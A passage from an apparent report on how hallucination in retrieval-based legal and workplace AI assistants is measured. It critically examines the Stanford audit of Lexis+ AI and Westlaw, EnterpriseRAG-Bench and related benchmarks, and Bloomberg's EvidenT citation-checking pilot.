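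Most assistants that answer from company documents run a search for every question, so the results with search are closer to their situation. But they usually search once per question, not once per claim. If an employee asks about carry-over and the assistant adds a remark about part-time staff, the search may not have covered the part-time rules. The operator can have the assistant run a second search for each claim in its draft and delete whatever the documents do not support, though this slows the answer.

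## Legal research tools: experts auditing finished products

HalluHard tests models, but a law firm buys a finished product. The product's maker chooses the model, the documents and the search software, and keeps most of the details secret. Outsiders can still audit the product by using it as a customer would and having experts check the answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination-Free?* with tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States.

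In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Vendors presented retrieval as the solution. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

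Both claims are narrower than they sound. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the executive at greater length, and he was talking mainly about made-up cases and statutes. LexisNexis promised that each link leads to a real document, which could be true even if the tool misreported every case it linked to.

### Products and questions

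Magesh and colleagues tested three products. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and templates written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably raised its hallucination rate by discouraging it from abstaining.

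The 202 questions were of four types:

- 80 on general legal research, such as bar exam questions or the four factors of fair use;
- 70 whose answer depends on the place or the date, for example because a court has recently changed the law;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels;
- 30 on simple facts, such as the year of a decision.

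The researchers preregistered the questions by depositing them with an outside archive before running the test. This prevents researchers from quietly dropping questions that the products answer well, though it doesn't make the questions typical of what lawyers ask. They had tried one question before preregistering, and they slightly reworded 15 others afterwards. Without the reworded questions, Westlaw's hallucination rate would have been 31% instead of 33%.

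### False law and false support

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct. A single false statement made it incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question. If the answer was correct, they checked whether the cited authority supported it. The table shows how this works for the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Correct? | Support | Result |
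|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Yes | Valid | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Yes | False | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Yes | None | Incomplete |
| No | No | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if the cited law applies, regardless of what text the retriever supplied. An accurate report of an overruled case therefore counts as a hallucination, as would the answer "10 days, by 30 June" from the superseded leave policy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for this kind of test, in which the authority must fit the jurisdiction, date and court as well as the claim.

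An answer from Westlaw shows that a legal research tool can cite a real case and still be wrong. The tool stated that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of "any part" of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. That case addresses this question, but the Court held the opposite, that the phrase refers to the property the banks lost, which was money, and not to the collateral. A lawyer who relied on the answer would be citing a case that defeats the argument. HalluHard would classify this as a misreported source.

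The researchers graded the answers using their legal expertise. To test the grading, another person independently regraded 48 answers and gave 85.4% of them the same grade, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for such a difficult task, but with so few answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 93%.

### The results from 2024

The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts:

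| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% (58–71) | 18% (14–24) | 17% (12–23) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% (35–49) | 25% (20–32) | 33% (27–39) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (15–26) | 63% (57–70) | 17% (12–23) |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% (42–55) | 8% (5–13) | 43% (36–50) |

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these figures because they seem to describe older versions of the products. The figures still refute the claim that retrieval had removed hallucination, at least under the researchers' definition.

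All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for the Thomson Reuters tools this was largely because they gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ from GPT-4 in their instructions and other software.

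Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's hallucination rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Length probably explains less than half of the gap. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and made errors at the same rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would contain a hallucination, well below Westlaw's 44%.

The rates also varied by type of question:

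| Hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or date (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Simple facts (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Retrieval helped most with simple facts, which GPT-4 had to recall from its training. It may make answers worse when the model can already answer correctly without it. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, Westlaw hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI not at all. This is one of 15 small groups of questions, so the result is only weak evidence.

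### Why the answers were wrong

The products list the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and infer what had probably gone wrong. Some answers had more than one cause:

| Share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
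| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one case of poor retrieval, Lexis+ AI responded to a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" by retrieving a source on "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. Lexis+ AI also cited inapplicable authority, which is authority that comes from the wrong court, concerns the wrong statute or is no longer valid. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case about deadlines in tax court.

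Westlaw's main problem was reasoning errors. It often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them, so better retrieval would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. In one answer, Westlaw stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

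The tools rarely agreed with a false premise, but only 22 questions had one, and ten of those were as absurd as the one about stolen sunlight. Graders also counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct only for these questions. On the ten questions that asked for a case holding the opposite of what a real court had held, Westlaw hallucinated three times and Lexis+ AI twice. Employees' mistaken assumptions are usually of this plausible kind, such as asking how to book ten carried-over days when only five carry over.

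Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both questions that falsely assumed the existence of a judge named Luther A. Wilgarten. In a similar exchange that the researchers published, the tool listed *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge, as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions. The retriever had probably matched the plaintiff's surname to the judge's first name.

### The dispute over the test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and had no results for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics objected that the two products it compared do different jobs. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company replied in *AI on Trial* that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its guides, and that it had provided access to the Westlaw tool in the days before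 publication. Magesh and colleagues say the access came after the first release.

The objection explains why Ask Practical Law AI left so many answers incomplete, but not why it hallucinated. In three of the four published examples, the guides the tool cited contained the correct law.

In the new test, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI (LawNext, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024). Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). It had already argued that researchers should set benchmarks and definitions in partnership with the industry (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024).

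LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted it, that they defined hallucination broadly, and that it had since released a better version of its product. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* still used the results to advertise a rate of accurate answers more than three times that of the rival Thomson Reuters product.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions don't represent everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. They wanted to test whether RAG had solved hallucination, and that didn't require representative questions. However, the 33% figure can't be read as the share of a typical lawyer's queries that go wrong. The unusual questions did not inflate the rates. Without the questions that contained false premises or asked for simple facts, Westlaw's hallucination rate would rise to 37% and that of Lexis+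 AI to 19%.

Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that academics should not be the only ones who have to provide evidence on marketed products. In the journal version, he and his colleagues add that vendors of legal AI tools still reported no benchmark results. The 90% figure can't be compared with the researchers' own figures without the questions and grading rules behind it.

### Later tests

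Vals AI's *VLAIR* series added a test of legal research in October 2025. The test gave 200 questions on US law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers overall and finished within four points of one another. According to Alexi's press release on Business Wire, Alexi scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of more than five points, so the test can't rank the four products. Even Alexi's lead over the lawyers is barely larger than chance could produce.

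The missing vendors matter more than the ranking. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) confirms that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw, the published scores will tend to come from products that did well.

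*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study also co-authored by Ho, again tests tools from the two market leaders. The tested features survey the law of all 50 states, so the study doesn't show whether the chat tools from 2024 have improved. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the reference answers from a compilation by US Department of Labor attorneys.

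| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. The published error counts imply that the right answer was "yes" in roughly 40% to 45% of cases. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have scored 55% to 60%, about the same as Westlaw.

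Some of the researchers helped to build STARA, a research tool. When they checked its apparent errors, they found that many were laws the attorneys had missed, and correcting the answer key raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. But they applied the correction only to STARA, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. Rescoring the commercial tools could even reverse their order. The correction changed roughly 140 answers from "no" to "yes", and if Westlaw and Lexis+ AI found those laws as often as they found the others, they would score about 65% and 60%.

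Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage in the test because it accepts only 300 characters per query, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers therefore had to give it less background, as a customer would have to.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems of their own from two retrievers and four models. On questions about the EU's data protection law, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20.1% of answers with keyword search and 36.2% with embeddings. GPT-4 hallucinated in 30.9% with keyword search and 20.1% with embeddings, so a retriever that suits one model may not suit another. Among questions drafted by legal experts, those with false premises had high hallucination rates, unlike in the Stanford study.

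The lowest rate in the study, 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on a French-language civil code, is doubtful. Das and colleagues define the rate as the share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim, yet they report that 16.6% of the same system's answers had a contradicted claim. The first figure should be at least as large as the second, so either they come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong.

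*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a test closer to office use. Experienced defenders ran 100 queries in NotebookLM, a RAG application, over a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, but this is not a hallucination rate, because the problems included missed legal nuances and incomplete answers as well as wrong references. The result shows that a small, relevant collection of documents doesn't guarantee good answers.

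### What a closed product hides

An audit of a finished product can find faults that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations removes the citation that would have alerted the lawyer to the problem.

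They could not confirm this, because they saw which documents the tools had retrieved but not which passages the model received. When an answer didn't reflect a key sentence, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to use it or never received it. The table of causes is therefore less certain than the hallucination rates.

The products also change without notice. The researchers saw Lexis+ AI's answers change during the study and couldn't tell whether LexisNexis had altered its own software or the underlying model. They also note that the same question can produce a different answer each time. To measure that variation, an auditor has to ask every question several times within a short period.

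Contracts make these tests hard to repeat. LexisNexis' terms prohibit automated access, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand, which is one reason they had only 202. Thomson Reuters sold its Westlaw tool to law firms but did not make it generally available for research, so the company could decide whether the tool was tested. Each query also reveals a test question to the vendor, who can then correct that answer without fixing the cause of the error. The researchers keep a random half of their dataset private for future tests.

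A company that runs its own assistant can avoid most of these limits by saving the retrieved passages with every answer and recording which versions of the model and index produced it. Before signing a contract, a company that buys an assistant can ask for the same records, notice of updates and permission to run automated tests.

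## EnterpriseRAG-Bench: a simulated company with half a million documents

Researchers could check the legal tools' answers against public court decisions and statutes, but a company's emails, chats and contracts are confidential, so nobody can publish a test that includes them. Onyx, which sells an assistant for searching company documents, compared its product with three rivals on about 220,000 of its own files. Desai and Rahmfeld (2026) reported in *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions* that Onyx won, but they could not release the documents. Onyx then used language models to invent a company called Redwood Inference and write 511,962 documents for it. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection and its 500 questions.

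### How company documents differ from web pages

Company documents are full of project codenames and acronyms that outsiders don't understand. Much of the text is chat, email, support tickets and call transcripts. Staff save files in the wrong folder, copy a document and change one figure, or leave last year's version next to the new one. Many documents are open to only some staff.

The near-copies make retrieval harder. Sun and colleagues measured how similar a document's embedding is to those of its ten closest neighbours, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.83 in Onyx's own files and 0.69 in a collection of web pages, so a search of a company archive has to distinguish the right document from more similar alternatives.

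Near-copies can also mislead a model that has the right document. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test by Seekr, an AI vendor, with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the right statement, two older models answered 95.0% and 92.5% correctly. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%, or eight and four more errors. When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1% and 30.4%, so retrieving the wrong document lowered accuracy far more than adding similar documents to the right one. *CoverSynth* (2026) uses a legal collection in which different clients have nearly identical documents, so a model can easily answer from the wrong client's records.

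### Building Redwood Inference

Onyx's staff and a language model first wrote a plan of the company: an overview, its main initiatives, a staff directory, and a folder structure for nine sources such as Slack, Gmail and Jira. The model then split the initiatives into projects of about 100 documents each. While writing a document, it could read others from the same project, so a ticket can refer to a decision that appears in another file.

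This was too expensive for half a million documents. For most of them, the model received only the overview, the initiatives, instructions for the type of document and the names of files on the same topic. The detailed list of topics was necessary because models tend to generate similar documents. When Sun and colleagues asked for 100 documents with only the overview as a guide, over 40% were very similar to another document in the set.

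EnterpriseRAG-Bench then makes the archive messier by moving 8% of the documents to the wrong folders, adding informal material such as hackathon notes, and creating near-copies with some facts changed. A near-copy may be in a different source from the original, for example a Slack conversation that updates a customer record.

Language models also wrote the questions, in ten categories. Of the 500 questions, 390 are meant to be answered from a single document. Among these, 125 share few words with the document and 40 require combining distant parts of it. Others require several documents from one project or every document on a subject. Twenty concern conflicting versions, and another twenty have no answer in the archive. As in LIT-RAGBench, the company is fictional, so a right answer is good evidence that the system found something useful.

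### Scoring an answer

An LLM judge first marks each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the gold answer. A correct answer can include extra detail but not contradictions or wrong quantities. In a separate step, a judge checks the answer for each required fact, and the share present is the answer's completeness. The leaderboard score for a question is the answer's completeness if the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. Document recall, the share of gold documents the system retrieved, is a separate figure.

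Suppose the gold answer to the leave question has three facts: 5 days carry over, staff must use them by 31 March, and unused days lapse. Plausible verdicts would be:

| Answer | Correct? | Facts present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 days, by 31 March. Unused days lapse." | Yes | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| "5 days, by 31 March, with HR approval. Unused days lapse." | Yes | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| "5 days, by 31 March." | Yes | 2 of 3 | 67% |
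| "10 days, by 30 June. Unused days lapse." | No | 1 of 3 | 0% |
| "The documents don't say." | No | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The benchmark gives the outdated answer no credit, which is an advantage over any check that relies only on the retrieved text. However, it does not penalize the invented HR approval.

### Revising the gold documents

In an archive this large, the gold document may not be the only one with the answer, or the best one. Before release, Sun and colleagues ran three search systems on the questions and had three LLM judges label each retrieved document as required, valid but unnecessary, or invalid. They discarded questions whose gold documents needed correcting.

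The same procedure can revise the gold documents when new systems find new evidence. A majority of the three judges decides each label, and ties favour the original. But the software changes the gold set only if all three judges' labels are inconsistent with it. If each judge had an 80% chance of noticing a missing document, independently of the others, the software would add it only 51% of the time. When the required documents change, a language model rewrites the gold answer and the list of facts.

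This caution keeps the answer key stable, but the labels describe whether a document helps answer the question, not whether it is still in force. A judge who hasn't seen the newer leave policy could consider an old one essential. The public leaderboard avoids sudden changes by scoring every system against the gold set from the first release and saving corrections for later versions.

### Keyword search comes first

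Sun and colleagues tested three ways of finding documents. Keyword search, with the standard BM25 formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Vector search compares embeddings. The third is an agent, a language model that explores the folders with file tools for up to ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, wrote and judged all the answers.

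| | Keyword search | Vector search | File agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 500 questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required facts present | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Gold documents retrieved | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| *Correct answers by category:* | | | |
| One document, some shared wording (175) | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| One document, little shared wording (125) | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
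| Conflicting versions (20) | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Every relevant document needed (20) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| No answer in the archive (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some judges favour their own model's answers, as the first FACTS Grounding judges seemed to. That may raise the scores in all three columns, but it can't explain the differences between them, because the same model wrote every answer.

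Most of the failures seem to come from retrieval. In the largest category, the three systems retrieved 77.7%, 48.6% and 61.7% of the gold documents, close to the percentages of questions they answered correctly. Once the right document is in the context, GPT-5.4 apparently uses it well enough to answer correctly.

Vector search did badly even on questions that share few words with the documents that answer them, the kind of question it should handle well. In RAGChecker's tests on public texts, vector search had beaten keyword search. Sun and colleagues suggest that it did badly here because company codenames rarely appear in embedding models' training data. That explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

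With keyword search, 18 of the 20 questions about conflicting versions were answered correctly. This is encouraging for the leave question, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The published scores don't show how many of the wrong answers gave the superseded value.

### Twenty unanswerable questions

All three systems correctly abstained on all 20 unanswerable questions. If a system fails on a share *p* of such questions, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

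p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A system that invents an answer to 14% of unanswerable questions would still get a perfect score on this test one time in twenty. If employees asked it 1,000 questions and 100 had no answer in the documents, it would invent 14 answers. Combining the three systems' results into 60 successes would not narrow the range of plausible rates much, because the systems were given the same questions and used the same model.

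A system can also pass these questions because its search is poor. Vector search missed more than half of the gold documents, and a model given nothing relevant should abstain. To interpret the perfect score, we would need to know how often each system abstained on the other 480 questions, which Sun and colleagues don't report.

### What the score misses

The judge never compares an answer with the retrieved text. It can catch an invented claim that contradicts the gold answer, but it is likely to accept one that only adds to it, like the HR approval in the example. Some questions also come with a list of statements the answer must not make, such as one that names the wrong type of database. These lists catch only errors that the question's writer foresaw.

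The benchmark therefore has no hallucination rate. The 31.2% of answers that were wrong with keyword search include an unknown mixture of abstentions, misreadings, outdated facts and invented facts. As in FACTS Search, abstaining on those questions scores no higher than inventing an answer.

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison. It simulates four projects, each lasting several months and involving more than 20 employees. A language model wrote a daily log of each project, then the gold answers, and then the emails, which could add details but not change the answers. The dataset is small, with 601 emails and 100 questions. GPT-5.4 answered the questions and graded each answer against both the gold answer and the retrieved emails.

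With a standard search agent, faithfulness to the emails was between 0.90 and 0.93 on the four projects. Completeness was only 0.52 to 0.67, and soundness, which falls when an answer contradicts the gold answer, was 0.75 to 0.88. The answers mostly kept to the emails but left out much of what the employee needed. Faithful answers can contradict the gold answer when the retrieved emails are incomplete or out of date, though some of the gap between faithfulness and soundness may come from the judge using two different scales. Every question has an answer, so the test does not measure abstention.

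### From a thousand documents to half a million

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested how much the size of the archive matters. They started with 1,144 documents, including all the gold documents and hundreds of misleading ones, and added the rest in stages. The questions stayed the same, and so did the model that answered them, Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the leaderboard score, in which a wrong answer gets zero:

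| Documents in the archive | Keyword search | File agent | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7% | 77.4% | 58.1% |
| 6,980 | 70.1% | 69.9% | 51.0% |
| 42,587 | 61.2% | 58.9% | 40.7% |
| 131,876 | 55.2% | 50.9% | 36.0% |
| 511,959 | 50.5% | 30.7% | 29.9% |

A demonstration on a few thousand files can therefore make an assistant look much better than it will be on the full archive. The same applies to research that uses part of the collection. *Follow the Entities* (2026) tests its method on 80 of the questions with 2,819 documents, so its results can't be compared with scores on all 511,962 documents.

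The file agent's collapse at full size was probably due in part to its tools. Its text search returned at most 30 matching files, unranked by relevance. That limit is generous for 1,144 documents, but a common word may match thousands in the full archive. The agent also ran out of its 80 allowed model calls on 31% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues gave it ranked keyword search instead, its score on a sample of 150 questions rose from 36.9% to 69.4%, compared with 54.8% for keyword search alone.

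The questions' wording may also favor keyword search, because the models that wrote the questions had just read the documents. After Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, keyword search still scored higher than vector search, by 12 points on the smallest archive. But the file agent then scored 9 points higher than keyword search. They reworded questions only for archives of up to 2,254 documents, so it isn't clear how large keyword search's lead would be on the full archive if people asked in their own words.

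### Superseded and forbidden documents

EnterpriseRAG-Bench has only 20 questions about conflicting versions, and all three systems tested could search every document. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) examines both problems more closely, using 80 invented policies, each with a current and a superseded version. Nine models answered 240 questions about these policies under different faults.

The retriever ranked the right document first for 89.6% of the questions when it used each document's status and year, and for 48.3% when it didn't. Two versions of a policy use almost the same words, so a retriever that compares only words has little basis for choosing between them. The improvement depends on accurate labels, because the 89.6% figure fell to 55.4% when Shams corrupted them. A company that wants its assistant to give the 5-day answer should therefore check that old policies carry an end date,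 or remove them from the index.

When only superseded policies were available, no answer could be correct. Only 15 of 2,160 answers in the main condition were grounded but wrong, so the data don't support Shams's conclusion that checking groundedness alone produces many false passes in this situation. The example answer is "unknown", so the models probably noticed that the documents were out of date. Old policies in real archives often aren't labelled as out of date, which would give a model less reason to abstain.

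The conclusion does hold for text from the wrong session, such as a document from another user's conversation. With such text, 77.6% of answers were grounded but wrong. In one case, the model replied "30 days", the figure in the text it was given, when the right answer was 45 days.

The results for forbidden documents don't measure how models behave, because the software blocked the document before the model could leak it. In 10,800 of the 38,880 records, the run stopped before the model received a prompt. That is exactly the number of records for denied permission, missing tool output and changed data formats without repair. Shams doesn't claim to test real access controls. A company can test its own by asking the same question from an account that may read the document and from one that may not.

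### Records that keep changing

The old version of a document is sometimes the right one, as an auditor may need to know last year's leave policy. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that EnterpriseRAG-Bench's conflict questions accept only the latest value. MMEnterprise-Bench simulates 30 projects with 7,140 records in total, including messages, emails, slides and charts. When someone corrects a figure, the earlier records stay in the archive. Some of the 1,613 questions ask which of two conflicting values applies, and others ask what a value was at an earlier time.

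| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 records | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 records | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 records | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.6% | 68.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Conflicts between sources | 36.3% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 46.7% |
| Values over time | 32.5% | 56.1% | 30.2% | 54.2% |
| Unanswerable | 65.5% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 74.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models struggle to resolve conflicts. But missing evidence must explain much of the shortfall, because the ten retrieved records contained on average only 41.3% of what the questions required. Retrieving 50 records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two kinds of conflict by 19 and 24 points. Still, the model made some errors even when the records contained the answer. In one case, the records showed that a team had moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model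 gave the current deadline correctly, but gave the same date when asked for the previous one.

The last row shows that the perfect score on Redwood's 20 unanswerable questions is a poor guide to results elsewhere. With ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.4, failed on 30 of 87 unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained correctly on 11 fewer questions with 50 records than with ten, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer.

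*CorporateBench* handles facts that change over time another way, by generating four fictional companies' documents from a database of those facts. The gold answers follow from the database, which makes them more dependable, but the documents are still artificial.

### How realistic is Redwood?

Sun and colleagues compared Redwood's archive with part of Onyx's own. The average similarity between a document and its closest neighbours was 0.83 in both, which is good evidence that the archive reproduces the problem of near-copies. The broader structure matches less well. They sorted each collection into ten clusters and compared the similarity of documents within a cluster with that of documents in different clusters:

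| | Redwood | Onyx's files | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

EnterpriseRAG-Bench predicted that company archives would show a wider difference than web pages, and reports that the figures support this. Onyx's files do show a wider difference, but Redwood's difference is much closer to that of the web pages. Redwood's documents are more alike than real ones, even across topics, because language models are bad at inventing irrelevant material. Onyx is also a single company in the same business as Redwood, so the comparison is weak evidence about a hospital or a bank.

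Redwood's Slack threads are also more focused and longer than most real ones. Slack supplies 56% of the documents but is a gold source for only about 17% of the questions that have gold documents. Confluence, an internal wiki, supplies 1% of the documents and is a gold source for 24% of those questions. The test therefore favours systems that are good at searching finished documentation. Language models also wrote the questions, and real employees may ask quite different ones.

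### A vendor's own benchmark

Onyx built the archive, wrote the scoring rules, checks other companies' entries and sells a product that competes on the leaderboard. Its benchmark page, *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), ranks that product first with 72.4%, ahead of OpenClaw with 68.2% and OpenAI File Search with 61.0%. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead over OpenClaw may be due to chance. DevRev's product also leads a benchmark that DevRev created, according to Compare the Cloud's *DevRev opens its enterprise AI benchmark to the industry*.

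The scores in the lower part of Onyx's list are harder to trust. Ten of the products score 50.2% or less, while plain keyword search, with a fairly small model writing the answers, scored 50.5% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable, but a commercial product should normally beat keyword search, which uses a decades-old formula. Onyx ran the comparison, and some rivals might have scored higher if their own makers had set them up.

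Releasing the archive, the questions and the code is still a large improvement on the February test, which outsiders could not reproduce. But any vendor can now tune a product to the 500 published questions, so Onyx could use its generator to add a private set of questions, like the one Google keeps for FACTS Grounding.

In an outside test, Sutradhar and colleagues adapted Onyx's open-source research agent to their simulated emails, where it scored slightly lower than the standard search agent on all four projects. The adapted agent is not the commercial product, and 100 questions about emails are not enough to show which is better. But the result is a reason to try an assistant on documents its vendor didn't write.

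## Assistants in real offices: Bloomberg's pilot and a UK ministry's Copilot trial

Staff in a real office ask questions because they need answers, whereas in a simulated company language models write both the questions and the documents, but nobody has prepared a gold answer for each question the staff ask. Bloomberg, the financial data company, and the UK's Department for Business and Trade both tried assistants with their own staff and published the results. Bloomberg mainly used software to check the links in the answers, while the department mainly asked staff whether they had noticed anything false. Neither checked every claim, so neither produced a hallucination rate in the usual sense.

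### Bloomberg's pilot

For a month, 55 Bloomberg employees in roles such as support, operations and compliance used an internal assistant in their daily work. They asked about 4,000 questions, for example about troubleshooting and internal policy. The assistant was an ordinary RAG system that searched wikis, policy manuals, knowledge-base articles and product documentation, and cited its sources with links. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe three recurring faults:

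- *Invented links.* The assistant cited a plausible web address that was not among the retrieved documents.
- *Citation drift.* The link led to a real document, but that document did not contain the claim.
- *Support that is hard to locate.* The document was the right one, but it was so long or badly organised that readers struggled to find the relevant text.

Kabra and colleagues say users met such faults frequently, but they don't report how often each one occurred or which model the assistant used.

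### Copying before answering

EvidenT, Bloomberg's remedy, makes the model copy out its evidence before it writes an answer:

1. The system sends the question to several internal search engines and collects the documents they return.
2. A language model copies the relevant passages word for word and gives a link for each.
3. Software compares each passage with the linked document and calculates the overlap, which is the share of the passage's five-word sequences that also occur in the document.
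4. If the overlap is above 0.7, the passage stays. If it is lower but above zero, the software cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If it is zero, the software looks for another retrieved document that matches and corrects the link, or drops the passage if there is none.
5. The language model writes the answer from the remaining passages alone, with a link after each sentence.

Clicking a link opens the document with the passage highlighted, which deals with the third fault. The extra steps raise the average response time from about 10 seconds to 12.

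The check takes little compute and works well against one common error. Kabra and colleagues observed that a model often starts a passage accurately and then departs from the source, so the software can cut off the invented ending.

A small change in the middle is harder to catch. Suppose the leave policy reads: "Full-time staff may carry over up to 5 days of annual leave into the next calendar year, and must use those days by 31 March or they will lapse." This sentence has 29 words and 25 five-word sequences. If the model writes "10 days" instead of "5 days", five sequences no longer match. The overlap is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, and the passage stays in with the wrong number.

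Near-copies, which Sun and colleagues found particularly difficult in company archives, create a similar problem. Two versions of a long policy paragraph may differ only in the number of days and the deadline, so the software could accept text from the old version under a link to the new one. If the model copies the old policy and links to it correctly, the overlap is still 1, the maximum. EvidenT also doesn't compare the final answer with the passages, so a mistake in the last step would reach the user.

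### The test on 500 queries

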